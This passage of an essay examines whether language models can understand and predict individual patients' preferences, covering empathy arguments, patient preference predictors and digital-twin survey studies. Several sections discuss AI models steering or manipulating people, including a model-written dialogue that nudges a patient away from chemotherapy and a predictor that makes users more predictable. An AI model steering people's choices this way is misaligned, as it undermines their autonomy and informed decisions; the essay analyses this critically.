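But testimony is often mixed. In another of their examples, half of the people who try durian, a strong-smelling fruit, quite like it and half find it slightly nauseating, so Mary should think her chances of liking it are even. If former patients were divided in the same way about life with a valve, the teacher's family would want to know which half she would join. Her history might help, for example if she has given up other pleasures without much regret, and someone who has never lost their voice can draw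 that inference. Testimony is limited, however, because people write about what they have words for, and those who write about their operations may not be typical. Someone who has felt something similar may notice what the written accounts leave out.

Nagel ends with a proposal that helps the other side. He suggests that philosophers try to develop an "objective phenomenology", a way of describing experiences to beings who cannot have them. He thinks it would leave something out, and that comparisons such as "Red is like the sound of a trumpet" are of little use, but that it might convey the structure of an experience. Structure can be much of what matters in a decision about treatment. A patient needs to know whether a pain will come in waves, whether it will let her sleep, and whether she will still be able to follow a conversation.

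### Doctors who have never been through it

Male obstetricians have never given birth, and many oncologists have never had cancer. Few people conclude that these doctors cannot understand what their patients want.

A defender of premise 2 can answer that the doctors have felt pain, fear and exhaustion, which are relevantly like what their patients feel. This is a fair answer, but it weakens the premise. If a bad toothache is enough like labour, the premise requires only that a doctor has been in some pain at some time, and it becomes doubtful that his own feelings inform his judgment. He has probably learned more from the hundreds of women he has attended than from his own toothache. Still, he has had both kinds of experience, so his success doesn't show which he needed. A better test would be a doctor who had never felt any pain, as is true of a few people with a rare inherited condition.

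A similar problem affects the most common reply to the argument, which is that cognitive empathy (working out what someone thinks or feels) does not require affective empathy (feeling something similar in response). The reply's claim is correct. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (Schaich Borg and Read, 2024) cites medical evidence that some people struggle to work out what others know or believe but respond normally to their emotions, while others have the reverse problem. Brain studies also associate the two abilities with different networks. Standard tests of cognitive empathy don't require any particular feeling. In one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the person taking the test has to say where Sally will look. In another, people name the emotions on photographed faces.

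The usual human example is the psychopath, who can read other people very well and feel no remorse about using what he learns. He lacks affective empathy, but he has been angry, hungry and in pain, so he has the first-person experience that premise 2 is about. Language models are usually assumed to lack both. No human case is quite like that, so evidence about people can show that understanding someone doesn't require sharing their feelings, but it can't show that understanding is possible without ever having felt anything.

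### Attunement at the bedside

*In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, 2021) gives the medical version of the argument. It allows that AI may be quite good at cognitive empathy, but it defines clinical empathy as also requiring the clinician to imagine, guided by emotion, what a particular moment, such as hearing a cancer diagnosis, feels like or means to the patient. On this account, the clinician's feelings shift with the patient's, and this draws the clinician's attention to the details that matter.

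They claim that a doctor's empathy has three benefits. Patients tell more to doctors who seem attuned to them. They also trust such doctors more and so are more likely to follow their advice, which matters because patients don't follow about half of medical recommendations. And people with cancer cope better with the diagnosis if they sensed empathy from the doctor when discussing it.

Only the first of these benefits has much to do with accuracy. Montemayor and colleagues describe a doctor trying to find out whether a patient was exhausted first and became depressed when she could not work, or was depressed first and then lost the energy to work. The diagnosis may depend on the order. Patients often begin with hints, such as saying anxiously that a headache "just kept coming back", and go on only if the doctor seems to have noticed the anxiety. A patient who senses no such response says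 less, so even someone who could interpret her words perfectly would have less information.

This counts against models only if people tell them less than they tell other people. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, in *In praise of empathic AI*, cite evidence that people often disclose more to virtual agents because they worry less about being judged. The teacher, for example, might tell a model things she would never tell her surgeon.

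Montemayor and colleagues also make a stronger but unconvincing claim, that a machine that attends to the right thing does so only by accident, because it has no intention to help. A smoke alarm has no intention to help either, but it does not go off in a fire by accident. If a model regularly found the one line about reading to her husband in forty pages of the teacher's letters, luck would be a poor explanation. A more modest claim, which may well be true but needs evidence, is that feelings are an unusually good guide to which line matters. A friend who reads "I suppose I'll manage" may feel a chill and stop there, while a reader without feelings reads on.

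Their argument does not rest on premise 2. They say that a person needs no special felt states to give empathy, and that their objection would apply even to a conscious machine, because the machine would still lack the social and emotional motivation to attend to the patient. This is hard to reconcile with their earlier statement that empathy grows out of biological experience. Their paper also gives little support to the view that a machine would understand patients if it could feel.

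### Being read accurately and being cared about

*AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (Perry, 2023) tries to explain why people respond well to empathic messages from an AI until they learn that an AI wrote them. Perry's critics quote her as giving two reasons. Once people know, they can no longer sense that anyone shares their pain or joy. Human empathy also takes time and effort, so a person who offers it shows that the recipient matters to them, while an AI gives up nothing. In *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (Rubin, Arnon and colleagues, 2024), Perry and her co-authors expect that AI will soon match or surpass people at recognising emotions, but they think it cannot convey real care, because it would respond just as warmly to anyone else.

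Later experiments support Perry's observation. Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* describes nine studies with more than 6,000 participants, who found responses more supportive and caring when they believed a person had written them, even when the wording was identical. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) explains such results by what empathy helps us predict. If a friend sits up all night with the teacher, the teacher learns that the friend will probably be there next month too.

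Because the responses were identical, the preference for human ones cannot be due to greater accuracy. These findings support the claim that people value a machine's attention less because it feels nothing, but they leave open whether the machine is worse at reading people. The teacher may reasonably prefer her daughter's company to a machine's even if the machine is better at guessing what she wants.

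Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, reply to Perry that the value of empathy doesn't depend only on the recipient's attitude. A parent's empathy is still valuable if the child doubts it. Attitudes also change. In one experiment, people who were led to believe an AI had caring motives found it more empathic. On whether empathy must be limited to be valued, they cite a study in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic and more willing to hug a member of another group. They suggest that the people hugged would hardly value the hug less because the other person believed empathy was unlimited. They also imagine a personal AI that treats one human as more important than anyone else.

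The reply is stronger on attitudes than on sacrifice. Someone who believes empathy is unlimited can still help only so many people at once, whereas a program gives up nothing by putting one customer first. But the exchange is about whether artificial empathy is genuine or valuable. Tagesson and Stenseke accept that there may be obstacles in principle to a machine sharing people's feelings, and their argument doesn't depend on whether a machine that can't share those feelings would misread people.

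Medical writers disagree about how much to require of AI. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, a plan for a review of the research, notes that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, so the objection that AI cannot feel sets a higher standard than the field normally uses. *Why care resists coding* objects mainly to AI replacing clinicians in dealing with patients, partly because AI has no first-person experience and partly because it is not answerable to the patient as a clinician is. Being answerable is valuable, but it does not guarantee that a doctor will judge correctly what a patient wants.

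### If models do feel something

Premise 3, that language models have never felt anything, is also disputed. Currie (2026) argues that GPT, the family of models behind ChatGPT, has no substantive point of view. Nagel left open the possibility that anything complex enough to behave like a person would have experiences. Montemayor and colleagues mention the philosopher Susan Schneider's worry that we don't know whether computer chips could support consciousness. Asking the model doesn't help much, because it learned to write about feelings from people who have them.

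If models had feelings much like ours, the argument would fail. If their feelings were very different from ours, premise 3 would be false as written, but a defender could replace it with the claim that models have never felt anything relevantly similar to what people feel. Models would then be like Nagel's Martians, intelligent beings so different from us that they might never be able to conceive of what it is like to be human.

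Such a model might even do worse than one that felt nothing. Suppose it had some state of its own when a task went badly, and took the teacher's word "dread" to refer to that state. This would be like trying to imagine a bat's life by imagining having webbed arms. People also make this mistake with each other. A former patient who hated the valve may assume that the teacher will hate it. Halpern warns against this, describing empathy as imagining how the situation feels given the details of the other person's life, rather than how it would feel to oneself. A model with no feelings has none to project, although it can still assume that the teacher feels what most people write about feeling.

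### Where models should go wrong

If models misread people because they lack feeling, they should do worse on choices that depend on how something feels than on choices that depend on plans or principles. A model might correctly predict who will get the teacher's piano and whether she would break a promise in order to live longer, but misjudge how much nausea she would put up with for another year of singing.

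A model should also make more mistakes about sensations that people seldom describe, or that everyone describes with the same stock phrase. It may do well on heartbreak and childbirth without having felt anything, because people have written about them at length. More text from the teacher should improve its predictions about her commitments faster than its predictions about what she could bear.

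If the medical version of the argument is right about attention, a model would also focus on the wrong things. In a long conversation with a patient, it would miss important remarks more often than a good clinician would. A fair test would give the clinician the same written transcript, because otherwise the clinician might do better just from hearing the patient's voice shake.

If having felt something relevantly similar improves accuracy, former patients should predict other patients' choices better than healthy doctors with the same information, and healthy doctors should do better than a model. If former patients have no advantage, a model's mistakes probably have some other cause, such as poor training or missing facts. Experiments on bodily concepts and on reading feelings test parts of these predictions.

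Someone who finds no such pattern can still hold that the model doesn't know what the teacher's dread is like. Jackson made the same argument about Mary in 1982, and it may be right. But Mary could predict what people would say about the sky, and a family that only wanted to know what the teacher would choose would have no reason to refuse her help.

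## The case that understanding has to be reached together with the person

Predicting the choir teacher's choice assumes that she already has a preference to predict. She has said that she could not live without her voice, but until she fell ill nobody had asked her to weigh it against a better chance of being alive in five years, and she may have no settled answer. If her surgeon asks what she would miss most, she might say singing, think about it overnight, and come back to say that she would miss reading to her husband in the evenings more. Some philosophers and doctors think this is normal. In their view, people often work out what they want only when they face a choice, and others come to understand them by helping them work it out.

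On a cautious version of this view, the teacher has a definite preference but her words leave it unclear, so somebody has to ask her. Defenders of prediction can accept this and treat her reply as more data. On a bolder version, she has no definite preference until she has thought or talked it through, so even a perfect reader of her letters would not find one. On both versions, a machine's lack of feeling matters less than its lack of opportunity to ask her, and a model that asked about those evenings might understand her better than a loving daughter who never asked.

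### Values that take shape in choosing

In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) defend a moderate form of the bolder version. They doubt that people always have "true" values that exist before their decisions and only need to be applied. One of their examples is an environmentalist whose family lives far away. Flying home would add to the emissions this person wants to cut. The decision depends on which commitment matters more to who they are, and they may not know that until they choose. Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just actions. Giubilini and colleagues cite more recent research which found that people's political views influence their basic moral dispositions as much as those dispositions influence their political views.

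They still allow for a stable self. They think a person's values hold fairly steady over the short and medium term, while choices and circumstances change them over longer periods. So the letters the teacher wrote last winter are probably a good guide to her values now, but letters from twenty years ago, when her husband could still see, may not be.

But steady values don't always settle a new choice. The teacher may have cared about music and her grandchildren for decades without the two ever conflicting. The cancer forces her to rank them, and no letter contains the ranking because she has never had to make it before. It is hard to say how often patients are in this position. Giubilini and colleagues rely on philosophy and on studies of moral and political opinion, and people's views on immigration may change more easily than their views on life on a ventilator.

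### Reasons, respect and the P4

Critics of the P4, the proposed model of a single patient, object to it on several grounds, only some of which concern the lack of conversation with the patient.

Sharadin, in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable* (2024), disputes the inference that language models should be able to predict medical preferences because they are built to make predictions. Models of the atmosphere also make predictions, he writes, and nobody expects them to predict whether a patient wants surgery, however much data they get. The comparison is a little unfair, since the text that language models learn from is full of people explaining which treatments they want. Still, he is right that skill at continuing a text doesn't necessarily make a model good at predicting a choice. He also points out that Earp and colleagues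 describe five versions of the personalized patient preference predictor (P4), that developers could build each in several ways, and that these would sometimes give different predictions for the same patient, leaving doctors no principled way to choose between them.

His moral objection is that a system rewarded only for accurate predictions can succeed by making people easier to predict. He cites research on video recommendations, in which people who started with milder material developed a taste for more extreme content. The objection has little force against a P4 for a patient who is already unconscious, because nothing the model produces can change what she wanted. It applies much more strongly to a model that talks with the teacher for years and then predicts her choices, which is the kind of system that people who favor conversation might prefer.

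Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, note that a language model's answer can change with the wording of the question, and that a relative who answered this way would soon stop being the patient's surrogate. Even if engineers solved this problem, they would still object that respecting a patient's autonomy means understanding and applying her own reasoning, which takes long experience of her and her story. A correct prediction could be pure chance. They add that only another autonomous being, with consciousness and free will, can fully respect someone's autonomy, because respect requires persons to recognise each other as persons.

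That last claim goes well beyond the need for conversation. It concerns who may decide for the teacher and leaves open who understands her. It would rule out a machine that had talked with her every day for ten years but allow a hospital lawyer who had never met her, although the lawyer would lack the shared experience that Starke and Jox also ask for.

Starke and Jox also worry about responsibility. Nobody can find out afterwards whether a decision to let someone die was wrong, as doctors usually can with a diagnosis, and somebody has to live with having made it. A P4 can't bear that burden, but it offers relatives a tempting way to avoid it. Starke and Jox argue that giving the family the final word wouldn't help, because few would dare to overrule a P4 that had proved more accurate than relatives. This is a plausible guess about how families would behave, but nobody has yet watched a family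 use one.

As Earp and colleagues summarise it, Gligorov and Randall's *Respect for Autonomy Requires a Mental Model* argues that a good prediction requires reconstructing a patient's beliefs, desires and fears about medical care and how these affect one another, not just listing preferences. Gligorov and Randall also warn that fear of other people's judgment often shapes what people say in public. If the teacher told the choir's newsletter that singing was her whole life, she may have been saying what the choir wanted to hear.

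Earp and colleagues reply that people also perform for their doctors, for instance by stressing family or faith and playing down a wish for freedom. This is a fair point, so a conversation is not automatically more honest than a letter. The demand for a mental model also doesn't exclude machines in principle. A language model that could work out from the letters alone how the teacher's fear of silence was connected to her husband's blindness would have much of what Gligorov and Randall ask for.

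### Marchegiani's dilemma

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the P4 fails whatever the patient has left behind. The argument runs as follows:

1. A P4 has two aims. It should predict what the patient would have chosen, and it should base the prediction on her own values, not on statistics about other people.
2. Her digital footprint (her messages, emails, posts and records) either contains evidence that bears directly on the decision or does not.
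3. If it does, her family and doctors can read that evidence themselves. The P4 is then unnecessary. It is also worse than the originals, because fine-tuning loses track of when she said something, to whom, and whether she was joking.
4. If it does not, the P4 fills the gap with general patterns from its original training. Even a correct answer then rests on other people's preferences while appearing to come from hers. The P4 is unhelpful and possibly misleading.
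5. So a P4 is always either unnecessary or unhelpful.

Marchegiani illustrates this with Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived on life support. Suppose that a month earlier, in a long and thoughtful exchange of messages, she told a close friend that she could imagine nothing worse than being completely paralysed. A P4 could at best repeat this without the context. If she had never written anything relevant, the P4 would still produce an answer, and it would seem just as authoritative.

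Marchegiani thinks a third situation is the most realistic. For most of her life, Alice belonged to a church that considered it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people, and she often wrote in agreement. Recently she confided doubts to a friend, but she kept telling her family that she agreed with the church because she feared their judgment. A P4 would probably reproduce the old view because it appears more often.

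Step 3 is the stronger half of the dilemma. Part of it applies only to fine-tuned models, because a model given the messages in its prompt can also be given their dates and recipients. But when a patient has said clearly what she wants, it is hard to see why her family should read a prediction instead of her words.

Step 4 is weaker, because step 2 leaves out most of what people write. Marchegiani's example of indirect evidence is a patient who orders Chinese food and watches horror films, habits that might be common among people who refuse life support. A prediction from those habits would not be based on the patient's values. But suppose the teacher never mentioned throat surgery, and wrote in her letters that she gave up driving without regret, hated having a nurse dress her after a fall, and left a touring choir when her husband lost his sight. Although none of this is directly about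 the surgery, we could learn a good deal from it about what she would give up and for whom.

In their original proposal, Earp and colleagues expected a P4 to infer the underlying structure of someone's preferences from this sort of scattered material. If it can, the prediction rests on her values even though she never discussed the decision, and step 4 fails. The model would also draw on general knowledge about what such a history suggests, but her daughter would too. Marchegiani concedes in a note that the accuracy of a P4 without direct evidence is an empirical question. She adds that it would probably have to outperform her own alternative by a significant margin to make up for being so opaque.

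Her alternative, the Patient Preference Retriever, searches for what the patient said without making predictions. Software converts each passage of the footprint into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A language model turns the doctor's question into two opposing statements, such as "I want to be kept alive with severe brain damage" and its denial, and the search finds the passages closest in meaning to each. The family then reads those passages in their original wording, with dates and links to the sources. In Marchegiani's sample output for Alice, an email to her sister about not wanting to live hooked up to machines appears alongside a message to her partner about not wanting to leave her children alone.

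This would suit the teacher's family in one way, because they could see when she wrote that she could not live without her voice and what she was replying to, and they know how she sounds when she exaggerates. But the retriever has trouble finding the same indirect evidence that the dilemma leaves out. A search for passages resembling "I want surgery on my throat" could easily miss a line about reading to her husband, which might matter more than anything she wrote about hospitals.

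Sorting passages into "for" and "against" also requires interpretation. The sample output lists Alice's registration as an organ donor as a sign that she may not have wanted life-sustaining treatment, but plenty of donors would want every effort made to save them first. The retriever is also worse for privacy, as Marchegiani acknowledges. For example, a family looking for views on life support might find evidence of an affair.

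### Deciding in advance

Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, accept that a P4 may be useful when a patient has left no instructions, but argue that even a very accurate prediction ranks below the patient's own deliberate decision. One reason is that a decision is better evidence of what she wanted. The other comes from Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who held that an advance directive is an act as well as evidence. Promises work in the same way. The teacher owes the school nothing until she promises it her piano, however sure her friends are that she would.

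Marco Annoni draws a stricter conclusion, which Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) set out and reject in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*. He thinks respecting a person's autonomy requires their actual, explicit consent, so acting on a prediction can never be enough. Otherwise, he argues, a doctor could secretly give a competent patient a placebo on the grounds that the patient would probably approve. Earp and colleagues answer that a competent patient's current choice takes priority over any guess about their values, so their view doesn't permit this. When a patient can no longer choose, they argue, acting on the values she held respects her more than acting on someone else's idea of her interests. They add that Annoni's standard would also condemn the emergency treatment of unconscious people.

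They are right about the placebo. But they too would consult a directive before a prediction, so the distinction that Funer and Hempeler draw still holds. It also raises the question of what software should be for, and Funer and Hempeler would like more of it to help people decide while they still can. The DiAD app, for example, simulates future states of health so that users can consider how they would feel about them and record their wishes. Another program shows users what percentage of people like them would want resuscitation if the chance of surviving to leave hospital were above 30%, and lets them decide for themselves.

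A P4 that drafted the teacher's directive for her approval, as Ballantyne and Style suggest, could work like this too. If the draft specified radiation, she might answer that this was right until she heard about the valve. On the bolder view, she would be forming her preference as she replied, and the prediction would have been useful even though it was wrong.

Daus (2025), in *Personalized patient preference predictors, being-towards-death and human autonomy*, argues that thinking about death helps people recognise which of their preferences matter most, and that patients who leave this thinking to a P4 may lose that benefit. If he is right, a P4 could undermine itself, because the more the teacher relied on it to predict her preferences, the fewer she would have worked out for it to predict.

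### Helping people say what they value, and steering them

Doctors have argued for decades about how much they should help patients work out what they want. Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel distinguished four kinds of relationship between doctor and patient. A paternalistic doctor decides what is best. An informative doctor supplies facts and lets the patient choose. An interpretive doctor also helps the patient find out what she values, and a deliberative doctor discusses with her which values are worth having. If patients often don't know what they want, an informative doctor leaves them to figure it out alone.

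Zohny, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Which AI doctor would you like to see?*, suggest that a language model could let patients choose the relationship they prefer. They gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model, the case of a 43-year-old woman with breast cancer and had it write a conversation in each of the four styles. The conversations closely follow the Emanuels' descriptions. But GPT-4 wrote the patient's lines as well as the doctor's, so the experiment shows that it can write such conversations but provides little evidence of how it would respond to a real patient who was frightened or changed the subject. Zohny and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had tested the approach with actual patients.

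Giubilini and colleagues propose a more personal aid called iSAGE, a model fine-tuned on the user's writing and past choices. They argue that people learn about themselves partly by drawing conclusions from their own behaviour, and that others sometimes notice patterns they miss. Their imaginary user, Alex, cares about her family but has taken a job that keeps her away from them. With access to her calendar, iSAGE could show her that she is visiting them less often and now seems to put her career ahead of them. She might learn something by either accepting or rejecting this description. Similarly, iSAGE could show the teacher that since her husband lost his sight, she has missed many rehearsals but hardly any evenings of reading.

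iSAGE did not exist when the paper was written, and the paper mentions several ways it could do harm. An environmentalist who learns that they have fallen short of their ideals might give up on those ideals. Someone who is told often enough that they put their career first might start doing so, which would make a false description true.

The central difficulty for the view that people form their preferences in conversation is that whoever asks the questions helps to form them. The interpretive dialogue that GPT-4 wrote for Zohny and colleagues contains a small example. The patient says that her children and her job matter most to her. The doctor then asks how she feels about chemotherapy, mentioning that it might have worse side effects and disrupt her work, but not how it might improve her chances. She says she has heard that it is tough. Two exchanges later, the doctor's summary of her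 values includes a wish to avoid chemotherapy if possible, and she agrees. A reader who saw only the summary would think she had this wish before the conversation.

Zohny and colleagues worry about language models persuading patients. They cite one experiment in which GPT-4 changed people's minds more effectively than human debaters did, especially when it had personal information about them, and another in which it lastingly weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. They say it is unclear whether a model told to persuade a patient would select facts to favour one treatment. Funer and Hempeler warn that software for planning future care may nudge people towards particular ways of expressing their values. Letting patients choose the style of conversation is only a partial remedy, because they may choose one that never challenges them.

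Human doctors steer patients too, but a widely used model could push very large numbers of people in the same direction. Steering is also hard to define on the bolder view, because if the teacher had no preference before the conversation, there was nothing for it to distort. The best available test is probably to look at how she reached her answer. She should have heard the benefits and drawbacks of each treatment. She should also give the same answer when someone asks the questions in a different order, and still agree with it a week later. Zohny and colleagues also suggest having a second model check whether the first has moved from persuasion to manipulation.

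### When nobody can ask her

All of this requires a patient who can answer. Funer and Hempeler cite studies in which a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lacked the capacity to decide when important decisions came up. After the teacher's stroke, someone must judge from what she has already said, and neither her daughter nor a machine can ask her anything more. Earp and colleagues (2026) argue that this uncertainty comes with incapacity and that no method can remove it. The sensible course is to compare the available methods and use the best. Some patients have no relatives or friends to speak for them, and for them it is hard to think of anything better than a P4 or something like it.

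Critics would rather have had the conversation earlier, through advance care planning, in which patients discuss their goals with professionals before a crisis. Starke and Jox say that this planning has amply proven its effectiveness and improves surrogates' accuracy. Earp and colleagues cite a review that found no evidence that it influences end-of-life decisions or makes patients more likely to get care that matches their goals. Both could be right, because surrogates could guess better on a questionnaire without this changing what happens in a hospital. Despite decades of encouragement, too few people take part, so there will be patients like the teacher for a long time.

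On the bolder view, if she had not formed a preference before the stroke, there may be no single answer to what she would have chosen. She might have chosen the operation after talking with her surgeon, or radiation after talking with an old friend from the choir. In that case, the standard of substituted judgment requires her daughter to identify a choice that doesn't exist, and a P4 that predicted surgery with great confidence would be overconfident. It could instead estimate how often she would have chosen surgery across many possible conversations. Researchers could hardly check such an estimate even on healthy volunteers, because each person can form a preference for the first time only once.

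Her values would still rule out some options. If everything she wrote shows she would have endured a great deal to stay with her husband, her family can reject an option that offers her a few comfortable months and little chance of more, even if they cannot say which of the two treatments she would have picked. They can also ask her husband what those evenings were like, which she may never have thought to write down.

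## Whether self-descriptions tell a model more than group membership does

A model could guess many of the choir teacher's opinions from her age, sex, education and politics alone, and often be right. Pollsters have made such guesses for decades, and nobody would say that this amounts to understanding her. If a model understands her as an individual, it should predict her opinions much better when it also has her own words. Researchers have begun to test this with digital twins, language models that receive one person's data and answer new questions as that person would.

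### Scores that need a comparison

People don't always give the same answer twice. Someone who says the government spends too little on parks may say two weeks later that it spends about the right amount, and no single prediction can match both answers. Researchers therefore often report normalized accuracy, which is the model's accuracy divided by the share of answers the person repeats when asked again. If a model matches 68% of a person's answers and the person repeats 80% of them, the normalized accuracy is 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85.

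Normalized accuracy is fairer than raw accuracy but easy to misread. Suppose 90 of 100 people answer yes to a question, and people repeat their answers 95% of the time. A program that predicts yes for everyone has an accuracy of 90% and a normalized accuracy of about 0.95, though it uses no information about any individual. Dividing by consistency adjusts for people changing their answers but not for how similar people's answers are to each other. A score therefore means little until we know what the model would have scored without the personal data.

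Normalized accuracy can also exceed 1. Suppose the teacher chooses between two answers at random, giving one 80% of the time and the other 20% of the time. She will give the same answer twice 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, but a model that always predicts her usual answer will be right 80% of the time, for a normalized accuracy of 0.80 / 0.68 = 1.18. The measure also doesn't show why her answers vary. She may have ticked the wrong box, or she may have no settled opinion.

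### Two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans

The best-known test is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 US adults for about two hours, following a script that sociologists had written for another project. The script starts with the person's life story and goes on to family, work, health, politics and money. Participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. They also filled in a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. To create a digital twin of each person, the researchers put that person's transcript into the prompt and told the model to answer as them.

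In 2024, the model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, and normalized accuracy on the survey was 0.85 from interviews against 0.71 from demographics. For their revision of November 2026, Park and colleagues rebuilt the twins with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. They also stopped scoring 27 survey questions, on matters such as religion and marital status, because the interview had asked almost the same thing. These are the results for the other 150 questions:

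| What the model received | Accuracy, Opus 5.5 | Normalized, Opus 5.5 | Normalized, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, race, party and ideology | 60.4% | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| The interview | 69.4% | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| The interview and the other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 0.86 |

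Most of the normalized accuracy of 0.77 from five facts about a person comes from people answering alike. On 132 of these questions, the demographic twins were right 58.6% of the time, and a program that gave everybody the sample's most common answer would have been right 57.2% of the time. A more informative measure is how much the personal data narrowed the gap between the accuracy of the demographic guess and the person's own consistency, which was 79.5%. That gap was 19.1 points, and the interview and survey answers together closed 12.4 of them, or 65%.

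A model can learn much more about people from their own words than from their demographics, but this depends on which words it is given. The paragraph that participants wrote about themselves was no more useful than the five demographic facts. They had to include their background, personality and demographic details, which may have left little room for anything else. By contrast, when the researchers deleted a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, and it was 68.7% when the model received a bullet-point summary instead of the transcript. For these questions, the content of the interviews mattered far more than the wording, although the transcripts had already lost the tone of voice.

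A newer model made little difference to this comparison. Opus 5.5 beat GPT-4o by about four points on average, but it improved almost as much when given only demographics as when given the full data.

### What the model got from the interviews

Park and colleagues had Opus 5.5 check 200 of the transcripts for answers to the survey questions. It found that participants had stated about 10% of the answers outright and implied another 31%. One participant said, "I've been on disability for about 17 years", so they are very unlikely to have a supervisor at work. Another distrusted banks and used credit unions, which suggests how they would answer a question about confidence in banks.

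A family could find the stated answers without a predictive model, like the direct evidence in Marchegiani's dilemma. The implied answers are more like the teacher's remarks about giving up driving. The interview twins were about five points more accurate than the demographic twins even on questions that the transcript neither answered nor clearly related to, and Park and colleagues don't yet know why.

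The researchers also trained a set of decision trees, a standard statistical method with no grasp of language, to predict each answer from the person's other survey answers and demographics. The trees were right 72.6% of the time, practically the same as Opus 5.5 with the full data. A method can therefore predict survey answers this accurately without understanding the people who gave them.

But the trees needed about 840 other participants' answers to each question before they could predict it, and Opus 5.5 needed none. This difference matters on the functional view, which stresses new situations, because the trees would be useless for a question that nobody had answered before. Given a numerical digest of the interview transcripts, the trees were right 61.6% of the time, no better than with demographics.

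Self-descriptions also helped more than demographics after fine-tuning. Park and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the answers of a thousand other participants. It reached 75.2% when it also had each person's interview and survey answers, but only 62.2% when it had their demographics instead.

The twins also answered more consistently than the people they represented. When the researchers ran the twins with the full data a second time, 95% of the survey answers stayed the same, compared with 80% for the participants after two weeks. If the teacher has no settled view on something, her twin will probably still give an answer and repeat it when asked again.

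### Where more personal data did not help

The twins were worse at predicting choices in economic games. In one game, a player decides how much money to give to a stranger, and in others, players can gain by trusting each other or by keeping their money. On a scale from 0 to 1, guessing the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28. The twins were off by between 0.27 and 0.29, whatever information they had received, while the participants' own second choices differed from their first by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how those values affect behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. This is a reason for caution about predicting a patient's choice of treatment from their letters, though playing a game for a few dollars is very different from having cancer.

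The revision also measures eight distortions in the twins' answers as a group. On single questions, the average answer is inaccurate, the answers vary too little, and their distribution has the wrong shape. Across questions, opinions are too strongly correlated, too much of their variation lies along a single dimension, and they follow political ideology too closely. The twins also react too strongly to experimental treatments, and in the games they act more like players who care only about earnings.

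Using the interviews and survey answers together, rather than demographics alone, reduced the first seven distortions by 46% to 64% and left the last unchanged. For example, the average correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.26 for the people themselves, 0.57 for their demographic twins and 0.38 for the twins with the full data. A person who is conservative about most things but wants stricter gun laws may therefore still get a twin with more consistent politics.

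In 2024, Park and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.98 between the effect sizes in GPT-4o's interview twins and those in the participants, but it fell to 0.68 after they corrected one of the five studies. The Opus 5.5 twins with the full data reach 0.92, but they overstate the typical effect almost fivefold, and five experiments are too few for such correlations to mean much.

Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth owns part of it. The researchers collected the data and did the first analyses before the company existed, but revised the paper afterwards. The revised paper reports several results that are unfavourable to such simulations.

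### Five hundred answers and almost no gain

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) found a much less encouraging result in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset on about 2,000 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions. More than half of the questions came from personality tests, and the rest covered demographics, reasoning, economic preferences and prices. In an earlier test with this dataset, normalized accuracy was 0.88, the same as Opus 5.5 later achieved from interviews, but that test didn't include a comparison with demographics alone.

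Peng and colleagues made that comparison. They invited the participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a certain article, whether they would apply for a certain job and what they thought of hiring algorithms. The researchers scored each twin's accuracy with partial credit for near misses. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one of six possible steps and scores 0.833.

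The twins scored 0.748 on average with all the personal data and 0.746 with 14 demographic facts, a difference that could easily be chance. The model scored 0.734 with no information about the person, and random answers scored 0.629.

For each outcome, Peng and colleagues also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's, which shows how well the model predicts who will score higher than whom. The correlation averaged 0.197 with the full data, 0.145 with demographics and 0.080 with no information. By this measure the personal data helped, but a correlation of 0.2 is only about as strong as the one between height and intelligence.

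They describe five distortions. The twins stay too close to the model's default answers, fall back on demographic stereotypes, and represent some groups better than others. They also lean toward particular ideologies, and they are more rational and better informed than people are.

Park and colleagues later ran the same checks on their own twins and got better results on the first two. Twins built from demographic data matched the model's default answer 75% of the time and the real person 61% of the time. Twins built from interviews and survey answers matched the default 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time. When the full data led the model to a different answer from the demographic guess, the new answer was right 64% of the time, while the demographic guess would have been right in about a quarter of those cases. This is the best evidence so far that a model can use what someone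 has said to tell them apart from their group.

### Why the two studies disagree

In Park and colleagues' revision, survey answers were as useful as interviews, so the lack of interviews can't explain much of Peng and colleagues' result. The design of an interview can still matter. *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found that interviews based on personality theory made the variation among simulated people more like that among real people.

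A better model doesn't explain it either, because GPT-4o had already gained more than nine points from the interviews.

The scoring method explains part of the difference. Random answers score 0.629 when near misses earn credit, but about 35% when the answer has to match exactly, so giving partial credit leaves less room for personal data to show an advantage. Peng and colleagues also compared their twins with a richer set of demographic facts, including income, religion and employment.

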